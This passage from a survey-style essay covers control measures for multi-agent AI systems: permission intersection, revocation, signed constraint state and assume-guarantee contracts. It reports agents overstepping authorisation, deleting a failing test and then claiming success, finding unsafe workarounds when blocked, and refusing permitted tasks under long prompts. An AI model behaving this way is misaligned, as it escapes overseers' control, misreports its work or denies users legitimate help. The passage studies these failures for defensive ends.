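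Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That conclusion is too strong, because the tasks came from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and agents probably overstep less often in ordinary work. But they counted only the actions listed for each task, so they would have missed any other oversteps.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. But an agent has to recognise that it needs to ask. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in business settings, agents read something before acting in more than 99% of 6,246 runs. Yet in 32.8% of runs where the action was unauthorised, they did harm before gathering enough evidence to decide. GPT-6 Astra did so in only 7.2%, but even that rate may be too high for the company to rely on the agent to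 protect customers' privacy.

### Authority that can only shrink

When an agent delegates work, the simplest safe rule is attenuation: the child's permissions must be a subset of the parent's. If Gᵢ is the set of actions that the i-th grant in a chain allows, the last agent can do at most

G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ,

the actions that appear in every grant.

Suppose the engineer gives the orchestrator access to three folders until 18:00. The orchestrator starts a drafting subagent, which starts a helper to add up the outage times. Two of the agents try to pass on access to a payroll folder that the engineer never included.

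| Step | Folders in the grant | Expiry in the grant | Folders the agent can open | Actual expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer to orchestrator | incidents, drafts, contacts | 18:00 | incidents, drafts, contacts | 18:00 |
| Orchestrator to drafting subagent | incidents, drafts, payroll | 17:00 | incidents, drafts | 17:00 |
| Drafting subagent to helper | incidents, payroll | 19:00 | incidents | 17:00 |

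The intersection excludes the payroll folder because the first grant doesn't include it. Expiry times combine the same way. Access lasts only while every grant is valid, so the helper's access ends at 17:00, the earliest expiry time, even though its own grant runs until 19:00.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses software outside the model to compute the intersection at each step, as in the table. *AGENTCAP* (2026) instead rejects a request for wider authority as malformed, so the orchestrator's attempt to pass on access to the payroll folder would fail immediately. This is stricter, but programmers can see from the failure that something is wrong with the orchestrator.

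In *CAPMAS* (2026), each child agent receives a restricted copy of its parent's token, a digital credential, while the parent keeps the broader original. The orchestrator could therefore give a separate mail subagent access to the contacts folder without giving the drafting subagent access.

### Why intersection composes

The intersection of several grants is the same however they are grouped. Intersecting the second and third grants first gives incidents and payroll, and intersecting that result with the first grant leaves incidents, as before. Changing the order of the grants or applying the same grant twice doesn't change the result either. Muruaga states these three properties for a rule that intersects the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data.

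Adding a layer cannot widen an agent's authority, because A ∩ B is a subset of A. If the security office removes access to the payroll folder in its layer, no agent in any of the million stacks imagined earlier can open that folder. The office doesn't have to read the other layers or test their combinations.

The rule that Guo and colleagues used to train models on conflicting instructions also intersects sets, but it drops a lower-ranked instruction when no reply would satisfy both. Because the model has to reply somehow, the rule needs a ranking, and changing the ranking can change the result. Permissions don't need a ranking because the software refuses the action if the intersection is empty.

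This gives the company an upper limit on what the stack can do, but not a prediction of what it will do. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proves that delegation can't exceed the original grant if software verifies every step of the chain and checks every action against the resulting grant. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that can reach the mail server through an unchecked route.

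The limit also applies to each chain separately, so two agents that may each make one purchase can make two between them, as Wei and Xiong point out. Wei and Xiong propose a shared ledger that reserves part of the budget before each action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies such limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems.

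Ordinary code can also weaken a limit between systems, much as a careless handoff does. Wei and Xiong describe a policy that allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The agent's credential lets it send mail to anyone, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Every check passes, but none enforces the restriction to Alice.

Some harmful outcomes require a combination of actions that are each permitted. An agent that may read confidential files and send external email can leak a file without exceeding either permission. Muruaga therefore adds a list of forbidden combinations. When layers are combined, the agent has only the permissions that every layer grants, and must follow the prohibitions from all of them. The software records what the agent has done in the session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. In one set of simulated attacks,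 this blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

The vendor summary shows the drawback of such a list, because the task itself involves reading confidential reports and then writing to an outsider. Muruaga allows a session's declared purpose to lift the restriction on a particular pair, as long as the purpose is fixed before the session starts and the model can't change it. Across 949 test cases, the full set of checks lowered agents' completion rate on user tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve actions the software had held.

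### Conditions, depth and revocation

A grant can contain more than a list of folders. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish several types of delegation:

- full delegation, in which the agent can do whatever the person can;
- scoped delegation, which covers only some actions or resources;
- conditional delegation, which is valid only in certain circumstances, such as inside the company's network;
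- temporal delegation, which expires;
- depth-bounded delegation, which limits how many times agents can pass the authority on;
- group delegation, which needs approval from several people.

Conditional delegation suits the review rule. The company could let the mail subagent send a file outside only when the security team's system has an approval for that exact version. If the file changes, it no longer matches the approval and the tool blocks it. Wei and Xiong give "review approved" as an example of such a condition, and in their model a delegated grant can add conditions but not remove them.

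Ibrahim and Li use a number K to limit the depth of delegation. With K = 0, the agent can't delegate its authority, and with K = 1 it can pass it on once. If the company set K = 0 for the mail subagent, no further agent could send the summary on that authority. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) requires the remaining depth to fall at every step, so a chain of delegation can't continue indefinitely.

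The facts behind a condition can change, so the system has to check them when the agent acts. In one of Ibrahim and Li's examples, a user called Bob delegates to an agent for an hour. The agent can view a folder only while Bob has access to it, the delegation is valid and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the folder belongs to. If any of these stops being true, the agent loses access.

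This helps when a correction would reach a running subagent too late, because the engineer can revoke the orchestrator's permission to send the summary. In *DelegateGuard*, revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it, so the mail subagent's next attempt fails even if no message has reached it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends checking authorisation at every privileged action and says that revoking a permission partway through a task must interrupt the agents.

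### Carrying rules as signed state

Access control usually covers tools, files and accounts, but many of the rules that agents lose are written in natural language. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, propose a way to enforce some of these rules. They call it constraint drift when a safety constraint loses its force during a task, and they describe five kinds, with examples from coding.

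| Kind of drift | Example |
|---|---|
| Memory | "Do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" |
| Authority | Permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit the production configuration |
| Information flow | An API key, which works like a password, ends up in a message between agents |
| Accountability | A log records a deletion, but not the authority for it |
| Utility-induced | An agent deletes a failing test, then reports success |

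The kinds can overlap. Memory drift in a summary, for example, may cause information-flow drift when a subagent sends the file.

Their remedy, Constraint State Governance, stores each safety-critical rule outside the agents' text. A rule becomes a signed record with a version number, a scope, a priority, an expiry time and a test that software can run. The governing software combines the active rules with the agents' permissions, labels on sensitive data and any revocations. It then issues a signed digest, a short code that changes whenever this state changes. Before a critical action, the software

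1. checks that the agent is working from the current digest,
2. works out what the action would read, change, delete or disclose,
3. checks these effects against the agent's delegated authority and the data labels,
4. runs the test for every active rule and checks the supporting evidence, and
5. carries out or blocks the action, and logs the decision with its reason.

The review rule's test still runs even if the orchestrator omits the rule from its brief. If the security office adds a rule while the mail subagent is working, its digest is out of date, and the subagent can't take a critical action until it has the new digest.

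Li and colleagues sketch a proof that any critical action that takes place has passed all these checks. They assume that nobody can forge a signature or produce two records with the same digest, which is standard in cryptography. They also assume that every critical action goes through the software, and that each rule has a test that judges the action's effects correctly. The last assumption is the hardest for the company to meet, because a program would have to recognise customer data in a draft that identifies a customer only by the time and region of an outage. When an effect is uncertain, the researchers recommend a repair, a sandboxed run or a question to a person.

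The evidence comes from replaying 4,979 recorded traces of agents working in healthcare, finance, law and business. A reduced version of the system checked each message, memory entry and final answer against a disclosure policy and removed forbidden content. The table shows how often sensitive information leaked.

| | No defence (%) | Filter on final answers only (%) | Check on every channel (%) |
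|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 27.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Messages between agents | 68.8 | 68.8 | 3.3 |
| Shared memory | 46.7 | 46.7 | 2.7 |
| Any of the three | 68.9 | 68.8 | 5.7 |

The filter on final answers made the output look safe but barely changed total exposure, because most of the leaks were in messages between agents. This is good evidence for checking those messages, but weaker evidence for the whole proposal, because the test replayed finished runs and the agents never had to work with the redacted messages. The replay also didn't test delegated authority or the effects of pressure to finish a task.

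In a further test on the same traces, the strictest policy removed all the forbidden information, but also all the information that the final answers were allowed to contain. A better-tuned policy kept all the permitted information and reduced the exposure of forbidden information to 1.7%.

### How mild policies add up

Some rules give a degree of concern instead of a yes or no. An email to an outsider might be slightly suspicious because it is late, and slightly more so because the agent has recently opened customer records. Kaptein and colleagues have each policy j return a score πⱼ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the proposed action would break that policy. They combine the scores with

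v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ).

Each bracket is the chance that the action complies with one policy. If the policies are independent, the product is the chance that it complies with all of them, and v is the chance that it breaks at least one. Depending on v, the software allows the action, pauses it for a hint or a person's approval, or blocks it.

When every score is 0 or 1, the formula gives the same result as intersecting permissions, since a single 1 blocks the action. Intermediate scores behave differently. Suppose the engineer asks the agent to email the vendor a meeting time, and each policy that applies returns a low score of 0.05.

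| Policies scoring 0.05 | Combined score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 14 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.92 |

If the company blocks everything above 0.50, the fourteenth policy stops a harmless email that no single policy came close to stopping. Kaptein and colleagues warn about this effect and expect a typical organisation to have from tens to a few hundred policies.

The combined score is also too high when policies overlap. If all fourteen raise the score for the same reason, that the recipient is outside the company, the true chance of a violation could still be 5%. Writing the same policy twice raises the score, whereas applying the same permission twice changes nothing. Adding a policy can never make the system more lenient, but one department's mild concern can block another's work.

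The scores are also uncertain. In the software that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the scores indicate how serious a concern is, but nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations. The researchers recommend running a new policy in a mode that only records its scores before letting it block anything. The company could also keep its few absolute prohibitions as separate yes-or-no permissions, so that changes to the mild policies or the threshold don't affect them.

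### What permissions cannot express

The main objection to relying on permissions is that they can't capture purpose, quality or judgement. "May send email" covers both the summary the engineer wants and a message that would embarrass her. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) illustrates the problem with a scripted day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's goals. Spending money, sending or publishing information, and deleting things each included both actions the goals required and actions that exceeded them, so a single rule for any of these categories would either block necessary work or allow overreach.

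More detailed permissions can narrow this gap. Wei and Xiong want permissions to describe allowed effects, such as disclosing one summary to one person, instead of granting access to a mail tool. This requires a reliable description of what every tool call can do, and they acknowledge that a wrong description would silently break the guarantee.

Tran-Truong and colleagues include purpose in the grant, as a label such as "contract.summarize/format". A subagent with that label can't use its authority for an unrelated purpose, send data to a new destination or widen its own grant. In 90 multi-turn conversations, the system reduced the leak rate from 0.844 to 0.20, and agents still completed all their tasks. But the system compares labels and doesn't infer what anyone meant. The researchers also prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of messages can't prevent every leak to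 an authorised destination that outsiders can see. For example, if the mail subagent may write to the vendor, it can put a customer's name in the message.

Li and colleagues answer the objection by narrowing what permissions must cover. They accept that "be careful with this data" differs in kind from an access rule, and would leave much of its meaning to written policy and human review. Strong checks would cover actions such as external disclosure, file deletion, delegation and changes to production systems. The company could use such a check to require the approval record, and leave the summary's length, tone and usefulness to instructions.

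This works well for the most serious limits and keeps the number of checks manageable. The company can also choose a cruder test that is easier to enforce, such as requiring approval for every external attachment, whether or not it contains customer data, though some harmless files would then wait until morning.

Permissions leave smaller breaches uncovered, though, and these are common. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 36.6% of the unauthorised behaviour came from tasks in which the unauthorised action caused no direct safety or privacy harm. One such action is adding a reaction to the user's own pull request without being asked. Few companies would set permissions to block that, so whether the agent does it still depends on how it interprets its instructions.

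## Whether behavioural specifications for stacked agents can be made composable

Permissions can keep the vendor email inside the company, but they don't settle how long the summary should be or what it should explain. Those matters stay in ordinary language, spread over several layers. The company could write each layer more carefully, as a behavioural specification that states what an agent should do and what it must not do. Such specifications compose only if they provide

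- a fixed meaning for each layer, so that different readers agree on which actions it allows,
- a combining rule that gives an answer for every set of layers, including layers that conflict, and
- checks on separate parts that guarantee something about the whole stack.

Long prompts rarely allow such checks. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) describes teams that fix one case by editing a prompt, only to break another, because every part of a long prompt can affect the rest.

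### Three rules that conflict only together

Suppose the legal department requires a 60-word disclaimer in every email to a vendor. The engineer asks for a separate summary of at least 30 words, and the product team limits emails to 80 words.

| Rules in force | Words needed | Words allowed | Can an email satisfy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer and summary | 90 | No limit | Yes |
| Disclaimer and limit | 60 | 80 | Yes |
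| Summary and limit | 30 | 80 | Yes |
| All three | 90 | 80 | No |

A company that compared these three rules two at a time would find nothing wrong. *SEIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow instructions, would also miss the conflict, because its rubric for impossible prompts counts constraints as conflicting only if at least one pair is mutually exclusive.

Comparing rules in pairs is enough to find conflicts among some kinds of rule. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), each rule assigns one verdict to a model's reply, such as "justified refusal", so any conflict involves two rules that give the same reply different verdicts. The paper checks each pair of rules with different verdicts using a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. Rules about word counts need a check that covers more than two rules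 at once, because the counts add up.

Thirty rules form 435 pairs but more than a billion combinations. A solver can avoid testing every combination by starting with all the rules at once. If nothing satisfies them all, it looks for an unsatisfiable core, a set of rules that can't all be satisfied together. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests removing constraints one at a time to find the core if the solver can't supply it directly. Here the core is all three rules, so the company would know that legal, product and the engineer have to talk.

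The company still has to decide which instruction gives way. Under the exact rule that Guo and colleagues used in training, the lowest-ranked one does. If legal ranks above product and product above the engineer, the agent drops the request for a summary and may send the disclaimer alone. But the limit leaves room for 20 more words, and most people would use them for a very short summary. A good rule for combining instructions would sometimes weaken one instead of dropping it, and somebody would have to specify how.

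These conflicts become common as rules accumulate. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, drew random sets from 36 types of rule about a short piece of writing and used a program to reject those that no text could satisfy. It rejected about 32% of sets of four rules and 98% of sets of twelve. People don't choose rules at random, so the rules in real stacks should conflict less often, but the people who write different layers often can't see each other's rules.

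### Named settings and open-ended instructions

Programs have long combined layers of settings without this trouble. If a company's settings file sets indentation to four spaces and turns tests on, and a repository's file sets indentation to two spaces, the result is two-space indentation with tests on, because the repository's file overrides only the settings it names.

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) gives a formal condition of this kind. Two contracts are composable if the sets of events they cover don't overlap. Combining them then leaves the requirements for each event unchanged. Numerical budgets can also be composable. *Agent Contracts* (2026) has conservation laws for the resources that agents delegate, so an orchestrator that gives one subagent 60,000 of its 100,000 tokens has at most 40,000 left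 for the others.

Two instructions can conflict even when they govern different aspects of an agent's behaviour. An agent that edits three lines can easily follow both "be concise" and "explain every change", but if it edits 200 files, a reply that explains every change won't be concise. Zhang and colleagues had to screen their benchmark for similar unintended conflicts, such as between an instruction to respond in French and an unrelated one to use English headers.

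Naming the settings helps only if they are independent. The company could call its three word counts "disclaimer length", "summary length" and "total length", and the rules would still conflict, because the first two count towards the third. Many instructions also have no obvious setting to name. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes every agent by its instruction, context, tools and model. A program can compare the tools and the model with an approved list, but it can't do the same with the instruction, which is still prose.

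Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, found a conflict between two rules for generated code whose wording didn't overlap. One rule didn't specify its scope, and the model applied it so broadly that it reversed a decision recorded under the other. When Mitsui asked two models to reconcile the rules by reading them, neither found the conflict in five attempts, but running the program on an input saved with the earlier decision exposed it immediately. The experiments produced too few of these conflicts to show how common they are, but they show that a careful reading of every layer can miss one.

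### Exceptions

Many sensible rules have exceptions, and reasoning with such rules is non-monotonic, which means that a new premise can cancel a conclusion that already followed. This never happens in ordinary logic, which is monotonic. For example, an agent told that files with customer data need a review can conclude that the vendor summary, which contains customer data, needs one. If it then learns that the security office has exempted this vendor, it has to withdraw that conclusion.

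When software intersects permissions, adding a layer can only reduce what an agent may do. This is one of the main advantages of permissions, and it is lost if any layer can add an exception. A new layer could then allow the agent to do more, so the security office has to read every layer.

Lawyers have the same problem with statutes and have three old maxims for it.

| Latin maxim | Which rule prevails |
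|---|---|
| *Lex superior derogat legi inferiori* | The one from the higher authority |
| *Lex specialis derogat legi generali* | The more specific one |
| *Lex posterior derogat legi priori* | The later one |

The maxims can conflict. Suppose that in March the security office exempts outage summaries for the database vendor from review, then in June requires a review of every file sent outside. The March rule is more specific, but the June rule is later. Both come from the same office, so rank doesn't settle which one applies. Lawyers often let the specific rule survive, on the theory that whoever wrote the general rule would have mentioned the exemption if they had meant to end it. OpenAI's chain of command uses rank and time but not specificity, so a later message at the same level would override an earlier one.

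Specificity can also be hard to judge. "Outage summaries" and "files for the database vendor" overlap, but neither category contains the other. The company could avoid having to judge it by letting only a rule's author add exceptions, and by listing them beside the rule. An exception in the product team's file would then have no effect on the security office's rule.

An agent also has to know whether an exception applies. If it searches for one and finds nothing, there may be no exception, or the search may have failed. Song therefore labels each required piece of evidence as resolved, empty, failed or stale. Unless every piece is resolved, the agent must withhold the action or pass the decision to a person, and name what is missing.

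### Contracts with assumptions and guarantees

An assume-guarantee contract splits a specification into what a component needs from its surroundings and what it promises in return. Engineers use such contracts for physical systems controlled by software. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply them to AI agents. If A is the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds, and G the set that fulfils the guarantee, a component M satisfies the contract when

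behaviours of M ⊆ G ∪ (not A).

In words, whenever the assumption holds, the component keeps its promise.

The mail subagent's contract could assume that the review service correctly reports whether the security team has approved a particular version of a file, and guarantee that the subagent emails only approved versions. If the review service's own contract guarantees correct reports, the assumption is met. The security office can then check each component separately and draw a conclusion about the two together.

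A contract whose assumption can never hold is useless, because any component satisfies it. Xiao and colleagues therefore check that some environment could meet each assumption and that some behaviour could satisfy each contract.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, set four conditions for composing two agents, where the first hands its work to the second:

1. The first agent's output has a type that the second accepts.
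2. That output, together with a rule about the handoff, meets the second agent's preconditions.
3. The first agent may do nothing that the second agent's policies prohibit.
4. If the first agent recovers from a minor violation, its output still meets the second agent's preconditions.

Condition 2 would catch a missing review, because the draft wouldn't meet the mail subagent's precondition. Condition 3 seems too strict. The company might sensibly let the drafting subagent read incident reports but forbid the mail subagent from reading them. Read literally, the condition would rule this out.

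The timing of a check matters too. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can cover everything, because some facts become available only later. In their example, a caregiver sends a robot to visit three rooms, and its sensors later show that one is closed for a clinical procedure. They propose separate checks on the plan, the surroundings and the execution, with each check's guarantee becoming the next one's assumption. For the vendor email, software could check the address at the start and the file's contents after drafting, but it could not compare the attachment with the approved version until the moment of sending.

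### What researchers have enforced and measured

Xiao and colleagues turn each contract into a small program that follows the agent's tool calls and blocks one that would break the contract. Their contracts use temporal logic, which describes the order of events. The review rule could read

(¬send U approved) ∨ G ¬send,

where ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and G means "always". Either the agent doesn't send the file until the security team has approved it, or it never sends it. "Approved" has to refer to the exact version of the file. When the program blocks a call, it tells the agent which contract was involved and, where possible, what to do next.

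They tested this on customer-service procedures in seven areas, including banking and healthcare, with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| How the agent received the procedure | Completed permitted tasks (%) | Blocked forbidden tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91 | 32 |
| In the prompt | 64 | 94 |
| Through a second model that judged every call | 24 | 98 |
| Through contracts | 90 | 98 |

The prompt made the agent refuse many permitted tasks, especially when procedures were long. The prompted agent completed 87% of permitted tasks when procedures had one or two rules, but only 18% when they had ten or more. The agent under contracts completed at least 77% at every procedure length. A newer model would probably handle a long prompt better.

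The contracts cover only what a program can detect in tool calls. They caught about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, and Xiao and colleagues attribute almost all of the misses to rules missing from the contracts. The researchers do test the whole set of contracts for joint conflicts, which would catch the conflict among the three word limits. Like Bensalem and colleagues, they leave composition across several agents to future work.

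Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish hard rules, where any violation breaks the contract, from soft rules, where the agent has a set number of steps to recover. They include results from an earlier paper by Bhardwaj covering 1,980 sessions with seven models. Agents met their hard rules 88 to 100% of the time. The software found 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts had missed. The researchers point out that those agents had no means of reporting them, so the figure mainly shows the value of measuring soft violations.

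Song writes separate contracts for the whole system, for each agent and for each delegation. A handoff keeps verified facts apart from guesses, and the next agent may not treat a guess as a fact without its own evidence. "Security has approved the file" would need a supporting record. Combined with the four fields that Sun and colleagues use to describe a blocked action, these rules would give a handoff much of the structure it usually lacks. Song reports no controlled experiment, so it's unclear how much the method improves agents' behaviour.

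### How small error rates multiply

Even if no rules conflict, an agent can still break any of them. If it follows each of n rules with probability p, and the failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of keeping each rule | All of 10 rules | All of 40 rules | All of 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
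| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

An agent that keeps each of 40 rules 98% of the time therefore keeps them all in only about 45% of tasks. To keep all 40 in 95% of tasks, it would have to keep each one about 99.87% of the time. The same multiplication applies to handoffs. If each of four handoffs preserves the review rule 95% of the time, the rule survives all four about 81% of the time.

If failures aren't independent, the individual rates give only a range for the combined rate. The chance of keeping all 40 rules could be anywhere from 20% to 98%. It is 98% if the agent breaks all the rules in the same 2% of tasks, and 20% if it never breaks two in the same task, because the forty 2% failure rates then add up to 80%. For the four handoffs, the range is 80% to 95%.

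Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how much two agents' failures overlap. Two copies of a small Mistral model worked in sequence on 6,000 retail and finance tasks, and ordinary code scored the results.

| Outcome | Expected if failures were independent (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeeded | 38 | 60 |
| Both agents failed | 15 | 36 |

In 90% of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both did. Multiplying the success rates, which assumes the agents fail independently, therefore underestimated how often a chain that needs both agents would succeed. The same assumption greatly overestimated how often one agent would succeed when the other failed, which is what a backup has to do. If the company has a second copy of the same model check for unreviewed attachments, that copy may well miss the same ones.

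A mistake by the first agent can cause one by the second, which explains some of the overlap. But failures also overlapped when agents worked in parallel and couldn't see each other's output. When the second agent used a different model, the 90% figure fell to 74% if both models came from the same vendor and to 79% if they came from different vendors. Across the study's three arrangements of agents, changing the vendor as well as the model made no consistent difference.

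Several rules for one agent can behave differently. Vasileva gave 15 models between one and twelve rules and found that failures on different rules were nearly independent. But each rule became harder to keep as others joined it. Across all models, the average chance of keeping a rule was about

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

with k rules in force, which gives 72% for one rule and 41% for eight. A test of each rule on its own would therefore overestimate how well an agent follows the whole list. Kutomanov models this effect separately from the position of the rule in the list, which earlier studies had mixed together. In that model, each doubling of the number of rules changes the log-odds of compliance by a fixed amount.

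The models kept all eight rules in 5.7% of Vasileva's tests. The average rate of 41% per rule doesn't predict this, since 41% to the eighth power is less than 0.1%. The main reason is probably that models differ. Suppose one model keeps each rule 80% of the time and another 20%, so their average is 50%. The first keeps all eight in 17% of tests and the second almost never does, so the two together average about 8%. Raising 50% to the eighth power gives only 0.4%. A company should make these calculations for its own model instead of using an industry average.

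Planning before writing didn't help the models in Vasileva's tests. Correcting a draft, or making five attempts, let them handle only one or two more rules.

### Writing more of the specification in checkable form

Supporters of structured specifications can argue that most of these failures come from leaving too much in prose. Companies already write access rules, budgets and approval procedures in forms that software can check. They could do the same with the order of steps, the owner of each exception and the contents of a handoff, then have a solver test the whole set before any agent runs. Xiao and colleagues found that one set of contracts worked unchanged with a weaker model, still blocking 98% of forbidden tasks, while the prompted agent using that model blocked only 45%.

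The difficulty is translating what people mean into rules that software can check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A wrong translation could be worse than a vague instruction, because the software would enforce it every time and the company would think the problem was solved.

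Newer models should translate better, and a person can check the result. Xiao and colleagues have a model translate each formula back into ordinary language for review. In Mitsui's method, a model instead lists the questions that a requirement leaves open and writes two small programs that answer one of them differently. It then finds an input for which the programs give different results, and a person picks the result they want. The saved record, which Mitsui calls a decision pin, captured the intended question in 85% of 40 tasks with one model and 90% with the other.

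The security office could use the same idea to define "customer data". It could decide whether a file that gives the time and region of each outage, but contains no names, needs a review. That decision would give software and people a fixed case to test against.

In Mitsui's tests, models followed the recorded decision on its saved input in all 210 programs they generated. They did equally well with a prose rule that stated its scope explicitly, so much of the benefit may come from making the decision at all. But the formal record also allows the result to be checked automatically, which the prose rule doesn't.

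This approach suits rules about amounts, approvals and the order of actions. For a rule like "explain every change", a program could check that each changed file has an entry, but not whether the entry explains the change well.

### A small core beneath ordinary language

A more modest proposal, like Li and colleagues' for safety-critical rules, is to formalise only the most important limits and leave the rest in prose. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that, under four assumptions, a contract setting such limits holds throughout an execution, whatever sequence of tool calls the agent requests. The proof relies on the system's models of what its operations do, so a wrong model could undermine the result.

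The core needs its own combining rule, such as intersecting permissions. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes another design, in which owners sign their policies and a formal algebra combines the decisions.

The core can also control the order of work. In Zhu and colleagues' system, a model divides a request into a graph of tasks that shows which must finish first, and ordinary code runs the tasks in that order. If the graph places the security review before the email, the review happens first even if the mail subagent was never given the rule. But because the model writes the graph, the company would also need to check that every graph with an external email includes a review.

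Blocking unsafe actions doesn't necessarily lead to good results. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which software blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. For example, if the software stops an agent from emailing a file, the agent might upload it to a shared folder instead.

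That result comes from one study, and the design of the core probably matters a lot. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, agents under contracts completed nearly as many permitted tasks as agents with no rules, perhaps because a blocked call came with an explanation and often a safe next step. A core that limits effects instead of tools, as Wei and Xiong propose, would also cover the shared folder.

The evidence favours including the review rule in a small core, because one mistake can expose customers and a night's delay does little harm. The disclaimer, summary and word limit remain unresolved unless the company includes them too, but the core would no longer be small if it included every such rule.

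### Leaving composition to more capable models

Capable people can follow both "be concise" and "explain every change" without a formal rule for combining them. They write one short sentence per change, or group similar changes together. If models understand what each author wanted, they can do the same, including in cases nobody foresaw when writing the specification. Formal rules could even hinder an agent by making it follow a bad rule exactly.

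Better models avoid many failures. Xiao and colleagues sampled recorded customer-service runs and found 417 unsafe ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 14 from GPT-5 and three from o1. In Vasileva's tests, GPT-5.2's chance of keeping every rule fell below 50% at two rules, while the newer GPT-5.5 reached seven. A company that spends a year formalising its handbook might find the formal version unnecessary with the next model.

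But a model can't infer a rule that its handoff left out. Better orchestrators would leave out fewer rules, and better subagents would ask more often, so this problem should also shrink. Omissions could still be too common for rules that protect customers.

Relying on an agent's good judgement also doesn't let the security office predict what the agent will do. Defenders of this approach can reply that companies don't derive their employees' behaviour from a handbook either. Companies rely on experience, supervision and a record of good decisions, and could judge agents the same way.

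That is practical for a single stack. If an agent follows every rule in 59 independent, realistic trials, the company can be 95% confident that it does so at least 95% of the time. The company could run such trials for the few stacks it uses most, but covering the million possible stacks in the earlier example would take 59 million trials. It would also have to repeat the trials for each new model, since Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that a reliability guarantee doesn't carry over to an upgraded model.
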